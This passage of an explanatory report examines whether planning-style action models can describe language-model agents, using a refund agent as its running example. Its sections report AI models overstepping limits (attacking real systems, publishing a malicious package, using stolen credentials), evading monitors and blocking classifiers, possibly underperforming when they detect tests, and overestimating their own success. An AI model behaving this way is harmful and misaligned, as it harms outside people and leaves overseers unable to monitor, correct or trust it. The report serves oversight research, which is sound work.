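If a recent order and an old one had different outcomes for the refund agent, the language model might propose "the order is less than 30 days old". But nothing would prompt this proposal if all the orders in the tests were recent. The method also assumes that a skill always has the same outcome in the same situation. If the agent fails at random to verify one customer in twenty, the language model may propose an irrelevant difference, such as the tone of the customer's message. Scoring each proposal on all attempts makes this less likely. The proof that SkillWrapper converges on a correct model also requires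 every predicate test to be correct.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system, UniPred, that relies less on a language model's judgement. The language model proposes how actions should change a predicate, and UniPred then trains a classifier for that predicate on the robot's own data. UniPred's success rates were two to four times those of methods that only prompt a language model. Both systems are designed for robots, so a company would still have to test whether they work on customer conversations.

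### A closed list of actions

A planner can work out every state that an agent with three tools can reach, but it cannot do this for an agent with a shell. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how far such an agent can go beyond what its testers intended. In the exercises, Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret data. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

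One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get an email address, but signing up required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. Nobody writing an action model for the exercise would have included buying a phone number. When the model couldn't find any cryptocurrency, it used a free disposable email service to open an account on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

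This can also happen without a misconfiguration. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Capability models partly avoid the problem because they list results instead of actions. A language model can also sort free-form commands into categories, as ATLAS does. But neither approach covers a result or a kind of command that has never occurred. Restricting the agent to approved tools and a closed network is more dependable, but it makes the agent narrow and much less useful.

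A classifier that judges each action before it happens can stop actions that nobody has listed, but unlike with a simple precondition check, nobody can prove what it will stop. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through one of its own classifiers. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the actions of an internal research model, whose run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with similar actions.

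### A fully visible state

A learner can't record an effect that is missing from its observations. The omission is especially misleading in a STRIPS-like model, where readers assume that whatever an action's entry doesn't mention stays the same. The refund agent's database shows what the company has paid to whom, but not whether the person in the conversation owns the account.

An open-ended agent can change computers its overseer can't access. The internal research model broke into an outside system during its exercise. Anthropic found that its monitor, which reads records of what models do, would probably have missed this if the model hadn't noticed the harm and described it. The commands and their outputs alone may not have shown that anyone was affected.

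The agent's commentary can also hide what happened. The same monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A predicate test for an overseer should therefore use the affected system's records where possible, such as the payment provider's log for the refund agent, rather than the agent's account. Some planning methods can learn from partly visible states, but they can't recover an effect that no record shows.

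### Outcomes that depend only on the described state

In an action model, how the agent reached a state makes no difference, but a language model's response depends on its entire context, including the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and any notes it has kept from previous tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five paraphrases of every task. Some language models did noticeably worse with the new wording, although most performed well despite simulated technical faults and renamed data fields. An action model of the refund agent could therefore be right for "cancel my subscription" and wrong for "end my plan".

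A language model's past experience can also change what it does. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective as it saw its own failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed. The later contracts were no harder than the earlier ones, so a capability model learned from the first contract alone would misdescribe what Sonnet 3.5 does on the ninth.

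The Anthropic incidents are a more worrying example. When the researchers showed Mythos 5 individual outputs from its run without the preceding context, it was much more likely to identify them as signs of a real system than it had been during the run.

A company can limit this problem by starting every customer conversation with an empty context and repeating each query with different wording and different earlier messages. It can also add predicates about the past, such as "the agent has already refused this customer once". An agent that works for days accumulates too much history for this to work.

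### Behaviour that stays the same

AIA settles a line of the model with one or two answers, which only works if the agent would give the same answers tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times and calculating

*C* = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks,

where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores 0.36. Scores were low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it. The agents usually chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied their order. For the refund agent, the order can decide whether a customer gets the money before or after the identity check.

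Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks that involve web browsing and files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier to achieve in structured tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent.

An agent can also change between tests, because providers update models without changing their names (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

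Even a setting, such as whether a model reasons before answering, can hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers to unrelated test questions looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an overseer should test the agent with every setting it will use.

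Kaplan's solution is a calibrated retest. He compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance, and he makes changes of known strength to find the smallest change the test can detect. The comparison with an unchanged model is essential. If the refund agent skips verification in 5% of cases and an overseer runs 200 tests on each of two days, the number of skips will differ by six or more about one time in five, even if the agent hasn't changed. When a retest does reveal a change, differential assessment can help update the learned action model. Kaplan tested only two small models, whose behaviour he had deliberately altered, so provider updates may be harder to detect.

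### A simulator that matches reality

In a computer game, the simulator and the real environment are the same program. For a language-model agent they differ, and the agent may act according to which one it believes it is in. In Anthropic's incidents, which involved four models and seven runs, all the models had been told they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems.

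Anthropic initially concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run, altering the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

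Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Rerunning an agent with one piece of evidence changed is close to what AIA does with a proposition, and here it showed that two models had attacked for different reasons.

Anthropic then tested several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Their rates therefore don't show what they would do in the same situation on real systems. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates.

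In an action model, "this is a test" is a proposition that is true in every test and false in almost all real use. The overseer cannot make it false with any query in a simulator, but can change whether the agent believes it. For the refund agent, a company can approximate real use fairly closely with copies of its database and payment tool and real past requests, then check the learned model's predictions against live logs. Nobody can build a copy of the internet, although the internal research model mistakenly concluded that it was working in one.

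Tests can also leave out the situation that matters. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

### Good-faith effort

The planning methods treat a failed query as evidence that the agent can't do something, or that a precondition is missing. An agent that recognises a test could deliberately fail, or follow a rule that it ignores elsewhere. The resulting model would accurately describe how the agent behaves in tests, but might not describe how it behaves outside them.

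*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all the models it examined have different internal representations of evaluation and real use. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

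Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change an agent's behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like a test revealed as much change as the others. He also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, despite having the best access, disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

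Deliberately underperforming may be hard to do well. Barkan and colleagues argue that a model aiming for a particular low score has to know which tasks it can solve. A model that overestimates itself would fail too many tasks on purpose and score conspicuously below its target. But this difficulty offers little protection against an agent that hides a single ability. The refund agent could refuse every unverified customer in tests without estimating its own abilities.

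An overseer should therefore treat positive and negative results differently. If the agent pays an unverified customer in a test, it is able to do so, whether or not it thought it was being tested. If it refuses, the overseer knows only that it refused in that test. EvalDetectBench can measure how easily models recognise a given test, and comparing test results with live logs may reveal a difference in behaviour. Neither method would reveal an ability that the agent has hidden in tests and not yet used elsewhere.

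### Asking the agent

The easiest query is to ask the agent whether it would succeed. Barkan and colleagues asked models this about 1,140 short programming tasks before the models attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

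On longer tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. In the contract experiment, overconfidence led the models to accept bad contracts, even though their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates.

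*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 difficult software tasks. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished solution. The last two columns of the table show how well these estimates ranked successes above failures (AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5).

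| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate afterwards | Ranking before | Ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution didn't help, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring even when it is wrong, though the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Asking the model to look for bugs first made the estimates more realistic. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

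The results are more encouraging for narrow agents. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matches their success rates better than older models' confidence did. Recent models have also become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. An overseer of the refund agent could use the agent's confidence estimates to decide which requests to test first, but shouldn't enter them in the learned model as facts.

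The questions in these experiments were about success, but an overseer also wants to know whether the agent would break a rule. The agent's answers about that may depend on who it thinks will see them. In Anthropic's follow-up interviews, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Kaplan adds that asking a model whether it has changed is no use, because whatever changed the model may also have changed its answer.

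### What an agent can do and what it will do

Even if every assumption held and the capability model were correct, an overseer could not infer from it what the agent will choose to do. Researchers distinguish an agent's capability from its propensity, which is its tendency to do something.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers built a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They kept the necessary exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant of it that Anthropic had trained in a way that encouraged cheating on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Both models could probably have carried out the attack, so a list of their abilities would hardly distinguish them.

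The queries used in planning research don't cleanly separate a language-model agent's capability from its propensity, because an agent that refuses a request may be either unable or unwilling to carry it out. If the refund agent complies with a request for "refunded and still unverified", the overseer still doesn't know how often it would skip the check for an ordinary customer who never asked it to.

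How often an agent does something also depends on the situations it meets:

P(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) · P(*a* | *s*).

Here P(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs in real use, and P(*a* | *s*) is how often the agent does *a* in that situation. Suppose one customer in a hundred is unverified and pressures the refund agent for a refund, and the agent gives in to one in twenty of them. With 10,000 customers a day, it makes about five improper refunds. If others hear that this can work and the share of customers who try it rises to one in ten, the agent makes about fifty a day, although the agent and its capability model have not changed.

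An overseer can use a capability model to identify which actions to worry about, and can estimate P(*a* | *s*) from repeated tests if the agent behaves in them as it does in real use. The overseer can learn how common each situation is only from real use. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions behind its 82% figure arise outside the test, and it regards building tests representative of real use as an open research problem.

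The table rates each assumption for a narrow agent, such as the refund agent, and for an open-ended agent with a shell, a browser and a long memory. "Repairable" means that a known measure can make the assumption hold well enough to be useful, but this requires more testing or tighter limits.

| Assumption | Narrow agent | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary with reliable tests | Repairable: most predicates are database fields, and contradictory cases point to missing ones | Failing: nobody can list the relevant facts in advance |
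| Closed list of actions | Holding, as long as software confines the agent to its tools | Failing, unless the overseer restricts it to a narrow agent's tools |
| Fully visible state | Repairable: the company's systems log most effects, but not who the customer really is | Failing: many effects occur on other people's systems |
| Outcomes depend only on the described state | Repairable: empty context for each customer, varied and repeated queries | Failing: the relevant history keeps growing |
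| Stable behaviour | Repairable: fixed version and settings, repeated runs, retests after every update | Repairable for updates, failing from one run to the next |
| Simulator matches reality | Repairable: copied database and tools, past requests, checks against live logs | Failing: nobody can copy the internet |
| Good-faith effort | Repairable in part: live logs can expose behaviour that differs from the tests | Failing: a hidden ability may first appear when it does harm |
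| Agent can predict its own success | Repairable: corrected estimates can help choose tests | Failing: estimates are too high and barely separate success from failure |
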